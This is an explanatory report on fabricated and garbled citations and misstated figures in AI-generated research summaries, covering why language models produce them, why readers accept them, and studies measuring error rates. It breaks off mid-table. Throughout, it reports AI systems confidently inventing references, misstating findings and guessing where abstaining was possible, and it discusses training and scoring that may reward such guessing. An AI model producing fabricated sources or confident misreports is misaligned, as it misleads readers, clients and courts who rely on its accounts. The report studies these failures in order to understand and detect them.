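# False Citations and Misstated Figures in AI-Generated Research Summaries, and Why Polished Reports Go Unchecked

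## What a generated research summary is and how it can mislead

A generated research summary is a text, written largely or entirely by a language model, that reports findings and cites sources for them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask these systems for literature reviews, policy briefs, market analyses and answers to medical questions. The result usually looks like a research assistant's work, with headings, figures and a reference or link after many of the claims.

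Some of those references do not lead to any source. Others lead to a real article that does not contain the claim, or that gives different numbers. Such mistakes predate language models. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, notes that scholars had long found wrong names, wrong years and even non-existent works in academic reference lists, mostly due to carelessness. A language model can go further and invent a complete, well-formed reference, because references follow rigid templates that are easy to imitate.

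### Three ways of producing a summary

The simplest way to generate a research summary is from the model's memory alone. In training, the model learns patterns from text, but it doesn't keep a set of documents it can consult. When a user asks for a summary with references, the model writes the references the same way it writes the sentences around them, without opening any source.

A search-augmented model runs a web search before it answers. Software gives the model the search results together with the user's question, and the model writes an answer with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, warn that some of these links may not come from the search results, because a commercial system can still write a web address from memory even with a search engine attached.

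A deep research agent searches and reads in many steps, then writes a long report with citations. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) simplify the agent to two tools and a stop command. The search tool returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, URL and text snippet. The fetch tool returns the contents of one page. The agent alternates between them until it has gathered a pool of material, then writes the report.

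Several copies of a model, or several different models, often share the work of producing a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, analyzed three open-source systems that do this and found the same roles in each. A "searcher" condenses the pages the search engine returns, a "researcher" turns this material into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the final report. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes another design, which tags every extracted piece of evidence with an identifier computed from the source's web address, so that the evidence can still be traced to its source after it passes from one model to the next.

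The component that writes the report may never see the sources. In one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, the orchestrator cannot run a search or open a page in full, so it works from its researchers' answers and from digests. In another, the digest of a web page covers at most 50,000 characters and omits anything further down in a long document. This second system also sometimes finished a report with citations to its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. Hirsch and colleagues compare the arrangement to a game of telephone.

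The three ways are also less distinct than they look. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on search snippets without opening the page, and agents that fill gaps in the evidence from the model's memory because the report's outline required something there. A long report from a deep research agent can therefore contain sentences the model wrote with no source next to sentences based on a page the agent fetched, and the two kinds look alike.

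### From the sentence to the passage

To check a claim in a research summary, a reader follows its citation to the source and looks for a passage that supports the claim. The claim can fail this check in three ways. The cited source may not exist, it may exist but contain no such passage, or it may contain a relevant passage that the summary misreports.

Rao and colleagues point out that whether a source exists must be settled before whether it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the consultancy PwC, uses three checks of increasing difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether the page supports the specific facts. A citation that passes an early check can still fail a later one, and most of the problems described below arise because readers, and some software, treat an early pass as proof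 that the citation would pass the later checks.

A citation may support only part of a sentence. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of an agent's research note on PwC's American firm, which had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in artificial intelligence. The note cited the firm's press release and added that the investment was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The press release includes the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent did not cite.

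### One finding, reported wrongly in several ways

The authors, title and figures in this example are invented. Suppose a 2024 article by Moreau and Lindt, "Early Careers after University", contains this sentence: "Unemployment among recent graduates rose from 5.4% in 2022 to 6.1% in 2023." A faithful summary would report that graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1% and cite Moreau and Lindt. Here is how the same finding might look with each kind of error.

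| Error | Sentence in the report (constructed) | Simplest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, according to Hartmann and Osei's "Degrees and Joblessness in a Cooling Economy" (2023). | Following the link or searching for the title: nobody wrote this work |
| Garbled reference | Graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, according to Moreau and Lindqvist's "Early Careers after College" (2021). | Comparing the reference with the title page of the real article |
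| Unsupported citation | Graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, according to Ferrand's "Student Debt in Six Countries" (2022). | Reading Ferrand, whose article exists and has no unemployment figures |
| Wrong figure, copied | Graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.8%, according to Moreau and Lindt. | Reading the passage |
| Wrong figure, calculated | Graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, an increase of almost a fifth, according to Moreau and Lindt. | Recomputing the increase |
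| Direction inversion | Graduate unemployment fell from 6.1% to 5.4%, according to Moreau and Lindt. | Reading the passage |

The statistic in each of the first three rows is correct, but its bad reference gives the reader no way to check it.

A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist. Some are crude. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified references that GPTZero, which sells detection software, had flagged in papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Most fabricated references are harder to spot because each element looks right by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists made up of surnames that are plausible in the field, and respectable journals paired with titles they never published.

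A *garbled reference* points to a real work but gets its title, author, year or identifier wrong. One of Ansari's examples cites an existing paper on testing the reasoning of language models, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. A patient reader can still find the paper. Ansari admits that the line between garbled and fabricated references is blurred, because a reference may combine several real elements with several invented ones. Titles are particularly difficult to classify because a model may closely paraphrase a real one, so a matching program needs a cutoff for how similar two titles must be to count as a match.

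Researchers draw that line in different places, and many use "hallucination" for everything on both sides of it. To build a test for citation-checking software, *CiteAudit* (2026) altered the titles, authors or other details of real references and called the results hallucinated citations. This report would call many of them garbled. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) finds yes-or-no definitions, similarity thresholds, weighted scores and sets of categories in the literature, and reasonably complains that this variety makes studies hard to compare. The division used here is close to the one in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which distinguishes wrong details about a real publication, references that match no publication, and misreporting of what a study found.

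Rao and colleagues call a web address that fails to open a *hallucinated URL* if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has no copy of it from any date, and a *stale URL* if it has one. In the constructed example, a link to Moreau and Lindt's article might be dead because the journal has rebuilt its website (stale) or because the model made up the address (hallucinated). The test is good, but its results are only probable because the archive has gaps. A genuine page that disappeared before anyone archived it will be classed as hallucinated.

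An *unsupported citation* cites a real source that either contradicts the report's claim or does not mention it. Hirsch and colleagues traced an example of the second kind. A search tool summarised several pages about a new office of the United States Space Force and added commitments to share tracking data that none of the pages contained. The researcher component faithfully repeated the commitments and attached the addresses of the pages. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note quite accurately, so the reader received an invented claim with links to real articles on the right subject.

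The errors in the lower half of the table are cases of *statistical claim distortion*, a term from *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). It means a change to the number, direction, scope or strength of a statistical finding when a person or a program puts it into prose. One type, *direction inversion*, reports an increase as a decrease or swaps which of two things is larger. Changes of scope and strength can leave every number unchanged. "Youth unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%" keeps Moreau and Lindt's numbers but applies them to the wrong people. "The rise from 5.4% to 6.1% proves that degrees have lost their value" keeps the numbers but adds a conclusion they don't support.

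A brain imaging study by Fan and colleagues illustrates the scope problem. They found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between obese and normal-weight participants. After they adjusted for body mass index, which had been used to define the groups, 8 remained. A summary that presents 10,041 as the effect of belonging to the obese group, without giving the adjusted result, misreports the study even though the number is correct.

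### What a click, a reading and a calculation can find

Verification here means opening a source or recomputing a figure to see whether the text is right. The quickest check is to click a reference's link, and adding a short search for the title catches most fabricated references. Whether the link opens is only weak evidence either way, since real pages vanish and a fabricated reference can carry a working link. In one of Ansari's examples, the reference has a valid identifier for an online preprint, but it opens a genuine paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who checks only that an academic paper opens would miss this. Comparing the paper's title and authors with those in the reference would take a few more seconds and reveal the mismatch.

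Readers have to read the source to catch unsupported citations, miscopied figures and reversed trends. For a reversed trend, searching for the numbers is not enough. Someone who searches Moreau and Lindt for "6.1%" and "5.4%" will find both, and may conclude that the reported fall is real. Automatic checks can fail in the same way. Fan and colleagues tested FActScore, a tool that breaks a text into small factual statements and scores how many of them a source supports, on summaries of clinical trials. One summary reported the opposite of a decrease found in the trial, but it reused numbers from the source and received a perfect score of 1.00. Another correctly reported an increase from 2.77 to 5.76 and scored zero, because the source showed the increase only through the two numbers and not in matching words.

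Even a careful reader can miss some errors. In the constructed example, the report correctly repeats the source's figures of 5.4% and 6.1% but calls the change "almost a fifth". The difference is 0.7 percentage points, and 0.7 divided by 5.4 is about 0.13, so the increase is roughly 13%, nearer an eighth. The source doesn't state the relative increase, so a reader can catch the error only by calculating it from the two figures in the report, without needing to open the source.

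### Two questions, and the evidence on them

An ordinary reader can do all of these checks, and the harder ones take perhaps a few minutes per claim. For a report with a hundred citations, that adds up to most of a working day, which is time the report was supposed to save. We therefore need to know how often these errors occur and why readers do not catch them.

The most direct evidence of how often these errors occur comes from tests that put fixed questions to named models and check the output. These tests can measure an error rate only for those questions and models, and companies replace their models every few months. Audits of published papers find errors that authors, reviewers and editors missed, but can seldom prove that a model wrote a given reference. An audit that looks for untraceable works will also miss real works cited for claims they don't support, a limit that Ansari concedes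 for his own material. Exposed cases from consultancies, governments and courts show how an error reached a client or a judge, and the consequences. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar reports went unexamined.

Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. One suspected cause is *polish*, meaning clean grammar, headings, tables and professional wording, considered apart from the content. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ask "What kinds of errors do we fail to see, and why?" They had people rate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the raters relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. This suggests that polish matters, but the exercise cannot isolate its effect because the tasks, rating scales and other conditions changed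 between rounds. Controlled experiments can isolate such an effect by showing readers versions of a text that differ in one feature, such as the presence of citations or a confident tone, and measuring trust and the number of errors found. However, participants may check more, or less, than someone with a deadline and a client. Studies of experienced professionals partly address this problem by testing them on the kind of material they handle at work.

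## Theories of why models make these errors and readers accept them

A fabricated reference doesn't require any malfunction. A model working from memory writes it by the same procedure that produces a correct one.

The fabricated citation in the constructed example, Hartmann and Osei's "Degrees and Joblessness in a Cooling Economy" (2023), could be generated one fragment of text at a time. After writing "Graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, according to", a model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Names often follow this phrase in the text it learned from, so surnames get much of the probability, particularly surnames common among labour economists. Software picks one, say "Hartmann", and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities based on everything written so far. "And" is likely, then another surname, then words that often occur in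 titles about graduates and jobs, then a year in brackets, with each choice sensible given the ones before it.

If the training text mentions one real article very often in this context, the probabilities concentrate on that article's authors and title, and the software reproduces them. Otherwise the probability is spread thinly over many surnames. The software still picks one, and readers can't tell from the page whether its probability was 4% or 99%.

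For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007, respectively. The dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. All three answers were in the right field, and ChatGPT named the right university.

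A model can guess much of a reference's title from the requested topic, but the topic doesn't determine who wrote the article or which digits end its identifier. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had models write about 12,000 references each from memory, on 50 computer science topics, and checked every field separately. Author lists were the least accurate field for every model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reviews earlier studies that looked only at references to real works and found that titles were the most accurate field and identifiers the least. The results differ on which field is least accurate, but a model can't infer either one from the topic.

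### A floor on the error rate

Kalai and his co-authors, three of the four from OpenAI, offer a more general theory. They start with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. They argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in that writing were true.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half false ones drawn at random. Use the model to sort the pile, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Now consider a false statement that the model wrongly sorts as valid. It makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, because the false statements share half the pile equally. But the model itself would write this statement with a probability above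 1/E, so it counts at least twice as much among the model's own errors. A related argument covers true statements that the model rates too low. The result is:

rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

V is the number of plausible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. V/E is also small for something like a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. So a model fresh from pretraining must write falsehoods on any subject where it can't tell true statements from false ones. It can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn.

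For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and his co-authors derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that 20% to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement would concern someone new. The model has no basis for that person's date, but it learned from text in which such sentences end with a date, so it writes one, almost always wrongly. Kalai and his co-authors conclude that the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

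The argument assumes error-free training text, independent facts, and a single way of writing each fact. Without the first or last of these assumptions, the error rate would probably be higher. The argument also assumes calibration, which is more important. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would be badly calibrated, so the minimum error rate applies only to pretrained models before further training.

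What counts as true is also debatable. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala defines truth only by the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes anything Wikipedia lacks, even something true. The 2025 version can use an ordinary definition of falsehood, and its bound holds under either definition because it assumes the training text is entirely true.

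The one-off argument doesn't explain invented references well, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They observe that scholars publicise their work, so an article usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other articles' reference lists. Few references should therefore be one-offs, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The argument still holds, because it sets only a minimum error rate, but it doesn't explain the errors above that minimum. They suggest a different cause, which they call a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text would.

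*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) has evidence for this. References written by GPT-4.1 grew more accurate as the cited work's citation count rose, and became almost verbatim only above roughly 1,000 citations. If appearing more than once in training text were enough, accuracy should have leveled off at a far lower citation count. However, citation count is only a proxy for how often a work appears in training text, and the study covered one model and one discipline. Its required output format also didn't allow the model to answer "I don't know".

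### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and his co-authors think these statements persist because of how the field scores models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore wins, and it would still win at 1%. Now deduct 3 points for a wrong answer. The same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. With this penalty a guess pays only if its chance of being right exceeds 75%. In general, a test designer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. Its own formula gives 3,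 as the *Nature* version has it.)

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. If each error instead loses 1 point, the average scores are −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini ranks higher.

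Kalai and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, in the question itself, that only correct answers would earn credit. It declined 1.5% of the questions, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. This shows that a model adjusts its guessing to an instruction, so the abstentions in the first run were not a fixed limit on what it could attempt. It doesn't show that benchmark scores made models guess in the first place, which would depend on how companies train and select them.

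In a further experiment that bears more directly on that claim, the team had a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducted a point for each error, so a company that measured only accuracy would reject the safeguard.

### Objections to the incentive argument

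*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives can't produce knowledge. It argues that the scoring account assumes a model can represent facts, detect when one is missing and adjust its output. The paper attributes falsehoods to the nature of generative models and says they would persist even with better scoring.

The objection goes too far. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty and are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The models in the *Nature* experiments also abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but they remained overconfident. With a penalty of 3 or 9 per error, all four large models scored below zero, worse than a program that always declined to answer.

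*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. This is compatible with the database program that makes no false statements, because a program that outputs "I don't know" fails to match the truth but doesn't mislead anyone.

Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but they do not separate the two experimentally. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a test that could separate them, comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest response differs.

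Besides benchmark scores, training often rewards answers that people prefer. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, train a second program to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that program rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second program learns this preference. If so, the preference that makes readers accept confident errors also helps to produce them.

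### Why a search engine does not remove the problem

A model given real sources doesn't need to recall references from memory, but it can still go wrong in several ways. The simplest is that it may still guess. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. Search also doesn't prevent miscalculations, such as calling a 13% increase "almost a fifth".

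A model can misread a source it has been given. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models short structured records, each with one to nine facts, to turn into sentences. The smallest models reversed the direction of a relation, such as making a parent the child, in almost 3% of their outputs and left out source facts in 7% to 10%. Both rates were below 1% for the largest models. The inputs were tiny, though, and accuracy generally fell as the number of facts grew.

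Details also disappear when one step of a system summarizes the output of another. Hirsch and colleagues compared such chains to a game of telephone. A step that receives only a summary can't restore a qualification that the summary left out, and small losses accumulate. If each of three steps independently kept a given qualification 95% of the time, it would survive all three about 86% of the time. Tests of real pipelines can show which steps introduce errors.

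Finally, information a model learned in training can override the text it receives. To measure this, Kochelka and colleagues took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made false versions by swapping in other names, dates and places of the same type. If the training interferes, models should reproduce the false versions less faithfully than the true ones.

In one of the clear cases, a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical year, despite an instruction to preserve every value. But on average, the false records scored only 0.05 lower for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling the models to treat all records as authoritative made almost no difference.

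Even that small gap may come from the measurement. The language model that did the scoring, Kimi K3, was more lenient than human annotators towards true records, by more than the gap itself. A different scoring model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the gap at 0.18 but agreed less well with the human ratings. Memory can override a supplied source, but this experiment gives little reason to think it often does. Writing a sentence from a few facts is also much easier than writing a report from dozens of pages, some of which contradict what the model learned.

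### Four accounts of why readers accept errors

Psychologists call the ease with which people process information *fluency*. According to the fluency account, readers mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth, so when a smooth paragraph feels right, they rely on that feeling instead of judging the evidence. If the account is correct, clearer prose will raise belief even if readers know that the clarity took no effort to produce.

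The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010) pooled many experiments and confirmed that people rate repeated statements as truer. The evidence that a text's appearance matters is weaker. A well-known experiment suggested that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled it with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. Neither set of experiments used long reports with citations, so the repetition effect may not extend to polished summaries.

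Under the *effort-signal* account, readers who trust polished reports are reasoning sensibly from past experience. Good formatting used to take time and skill, and people who took care over presentation had often taken care over the content too. An opinion piece in Observer describes how an executive could infer from a polished research deck that skilled people had spent weeks on the question. The signal works only while careless authors find polish hard to produce. Suppose half of all reports are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones look polished. A polished report is then careful with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If software lets 90% of careless authors produce polished reports too, the probability falls to 50%, and polish no longer carries any information.

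The effort-signal account predicts that polish will increase readers' trust less as they learn how little effort it now takes. Readers will still trust a polished report if they don't know that a machine wrote it, or if they keep the old habit of treating polish as a sign of effort.

Readers may also accept errors because of *automation bias*, a tendency to defer to automated systems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with a simulated flight task. Participants with a computer aid missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise. If the same bias affects readers of research summaries, they should accept more errors in a text they believe a machine wrote than in the same text from a person, and some should do so even with the contradicting source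 in view.

The *cost account* needs no bias at all. Let p be the reader's estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong, L the loss if a wrong claim gets through, and C the cost of checking. Assuming that a check always finds the error, the reader should check only if

p × L > C

Suppose checking a claim takes 5 minutes and an undetected error loses the reader an hour later. Checking saves time only if the chance of an error exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. If a system gets 20% of claims wrong, skipping a check loses an average of 12 minutes, so the reader checks everything and catches all 20 errors in 100 claims. If a more accurate system gets 5% wrong, skipping a check loses an average of only 3 minutes, less than the check takes. The reader therefore stops checking, and the final report contains 5 errors per 100 claims, making it less accurate than the checked report from the less accurate system.

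Skipping the checks is reasonable here, because checking 100 claims would take 500 minutes and the 5 errors would lose the reader only 300. Readers check too little when the loss falls on someone else, such as a client or a court, because their own L is then too small. They also check too little when their estimate of p is too low, for instance because they have spot-checked ten easy claims and found them all correct.

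Journalists have described behaviour that fits this account. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people may stop checking if the systems become accurate often enough, and that checking can take up the hours the tools saved. It also reports a March 2026 paper which found that service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In the formula, their L was close to zero. The Observer piece adds that the cost of producing research has fallen while the cost of verifying it has not, so C now makes up a larger share of the whole job. Both articles illustrate the account but do not test it.

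### Predictions that differ

The accounts overlap, and more than one may apply to the same reader. Fluency, polish and trust in machines could all lower the reader's estimate of the chance of an error. If so, they explain where that estimate comes from, and the effort account explains what the reader does with it. Observing that people accept polished errors can't show which account is right. The reliance on surface cues that Oliveira and colleagues saw in denser tasks fits the fluency account, but such tasks also take longer to check, so the effort account predicts it too.

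Experiments can separate the accounts by changing one thing at a time and leaving the errors in place.

| What the experimenter changes | Fluency | Effort signal | Automation bias | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the prose easier to read, with no sign of extra effort | Belief rises | No change | No change | No change if p stays the same |
| Tells readers that software added the polish for free | Polish still raises belief | Polish loses its effect | No clear prediction | Less effect, if readers revise p upwards |
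| Labels the same text as written by a machine instead of a person | No change | Polish counts for less | Acceptance rises | Depends on which author readers think errs more |
| Puts the source passage beside each claim | Little change | Little change | Some readers still follow the text | Checking rises sharply |
| Makes readers pay for errors they miss | Little change | Little change | Little change | Checking rises |

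Showing readers the source passage beside the claim is the clearest test, because checking then takes only a few seconds. If readers then catch most errors, the time and effort of checking were the main obstacle, and tools that bring sources closer to claims should help. If they still miss errors that contradict a passage on the same screen, making checks easier won't be enough.

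## Tests of whether cited sources exist and support the text

Researchers who test named models report that anywhere from 3% to 95% of the references or links lead to no source. The rate depends partly on the model, but also on whether it could search the web, how obscure the topic was and what the researchers counted as an error.

### References written from memory

Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models behind early ChatGPT, for short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, as Linardon, Jarman and colleagues recount in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. The fabricated references always named a real journal, according to Rao and colleagues,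 and included a hyperlink more often than the real ones (18% against 5%).

Linardon and colleagues tested whether the rate depends on how much people have written about a topic. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one specialised on digital treatments, with at least 20 references per review. Researchers have studied major depression heavily, binge eating disorder less, and body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice) less still.

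GPT-4o produced 176 references. The team searched for each in several databases and, if that failed, in the relevant journal issue. They found no source for 35 of them, or 20%. The share without a source was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4.1 reproduces much-cited works more accurately than little-cited ones. When asked for a narrower review, GPT-4o fabricated a larger share of references for binge eating disorder (46%, against 17% for a broader review) but a somewhat smaller share for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%). The team ran each prompt only once, so a single unusual review could have shifted any of these figures.

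Of the 141 references to real works, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI, a permanent code that links to an article. Fabricated and faulty references together made up 99 of the 176, or 56%, although the paper's abstract describes this as "nearly two-thirds". The abstract also gives the share of accurate references on body dysmorphic disorder as 59%, but the counts in the results (10 of 34) work out to 29%. GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles.

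Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested newer models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease. In March 2026 they gave ten topics to GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 through the ordinary web interfaces, with search switched off. For each topic, they asked for ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later and told the model not to make any up. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, scored the references from 0 (accurate) to 3 (completely fabricated). They agreed on 286 of the 300.

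More than half of the references (55%) contained an error, and 28% were fabricated. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8%, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. GPT-5.3 fabricated a larger share than GPT-4 had in 2023, but the comparison is loose because the specialty is narrow and recent articles have had less time to appear in training data. Results also varied widely by topic. Grok-4 made no errors in its ten references on raised pressure inside the skull but got all ten wrong on each of two other topics. Each model answered each topic only once, so the results don't show how much of this variation would recur.

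In the same data, 54% of the fabricated references had neither a DOI nor a number from PubMed, the main index of medical articles, compared with 14% of the accurate ones. That works out to about 102 of the 300 references without an identifier, of which 46 (45%) were fabricated. A missing identifier is a good reason for suspicion, but having one does not show that a reference is real, since 39 of the 198 references with an identifier (20%) were also fabricated.

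### Why the rates differ so much

Changing the definition of an error can more than double the reported error rate. For the same 100 references from GPT-5.3, Seifi and Seyfi report an error rate of 69% counting any mistake, 44% counting only serious ones (a wrong title, author, journal or year, or a work that doesn't exist), and 27% counting only references that are entirely fabricated.

*GhostCite* found the widest range in the share of invalid references, from 14% to 95% depending on the model. It had 13 models write 375,440 references across 40 areas of computer science. Software searched several databases and the web for the title closest to each reference's, and marked the reference invalid unless the similarity between the two titles exceeded 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

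In the constructed example from earlier, the real title "Early Careers after University" was garbled into "Early Careers after College". Changing one into the other takes 9 single-letter edits in a title of 30 characters. If similarity is 1 minus the ratio of edits to length, the score is 0.70, so under this rule the software marks the reference as invalid. A human checker might trace it to the real article and count it as real but wrong. The rule also ignores authors and years, so it wrongly accepts a real title with invented authors.

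*GhostCite* provides evidence that the cutoff is reasonable. Only 0.4% of references from published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those the models wrote. The software therefore seldom rejects a correctly copied reference. However, these rates don't separate rejected references that were garbled from those that were fabricated.

A model's accuracy also depends on the task. DeepSeek-V3 did best in the neurocritical care test but far worse than Grok 3 and ChatGPT-4o in a test by Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They took the conclusions of 93 retracted articles on stem cells and asked each model which study had reached each one. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated references in 82 of its 93 answers, Grok 3 in 15 and ChatGPT-4o in 5. DeepSeek-V3 also fabricated a reference for every one of 20 articles that had not been retracted.

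DeepSeek-V3's results probably reversed largely because a model asked for any ten articles on a topic can pick famous ones, but can't choose the article when asked about a particular one. Web access may explain some of the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and the other models, since ChatGPT linked to the relevant articles in one batch of answers, which suggests that it was searching. DeepSeek may also have changed the model between the two tests without renaming it.

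Newer models are not reliably better at avoiding fabricated references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, compared models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The fabricated share of references rose from 10.2% to 20.1% between DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro, and from 5.3% to 13.8% between Kimi K2 and K2.6. It stayed flat for one pair of Qwen models and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for another. But the newer models cited far more, so the number of fabricated references per answer grew in all four pairs.

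*ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that this happens because developers now train models to search and cite what they find, and the models may keep citing when they have no search tool. If so, training that improves a model's performance with search could worsen its performance without it, and tests without search would poorly predict how the model performs in a research product.

### Links from systems that search

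Rao and colleagues found that web search does not eliminate fabricated addresses. Search should still reduce them, because the model can copy an address instead of composing one. In a narrower medical study by Wu and colleagues (2025), as Rao and colleagues describe it, models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while those with search invented none.

One test used DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English that comes with stored answers from 23 systems. Software extracted the web addresses from the answers and requested each page. If the server returned an error or did not respond, the software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, to separate stale addresses from hallucinated ones. It did not count a "403" response as a failure, because many sites use it to block automated visitors.

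Rao and colleagues report results for ten systems from three companies. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Links | Do not open | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% [1.7, 4.4] | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% [2.4, 4.1] | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% [3.0, 4.1] | 6.6% |
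| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% [3.7, 5.4] | 0.8% |
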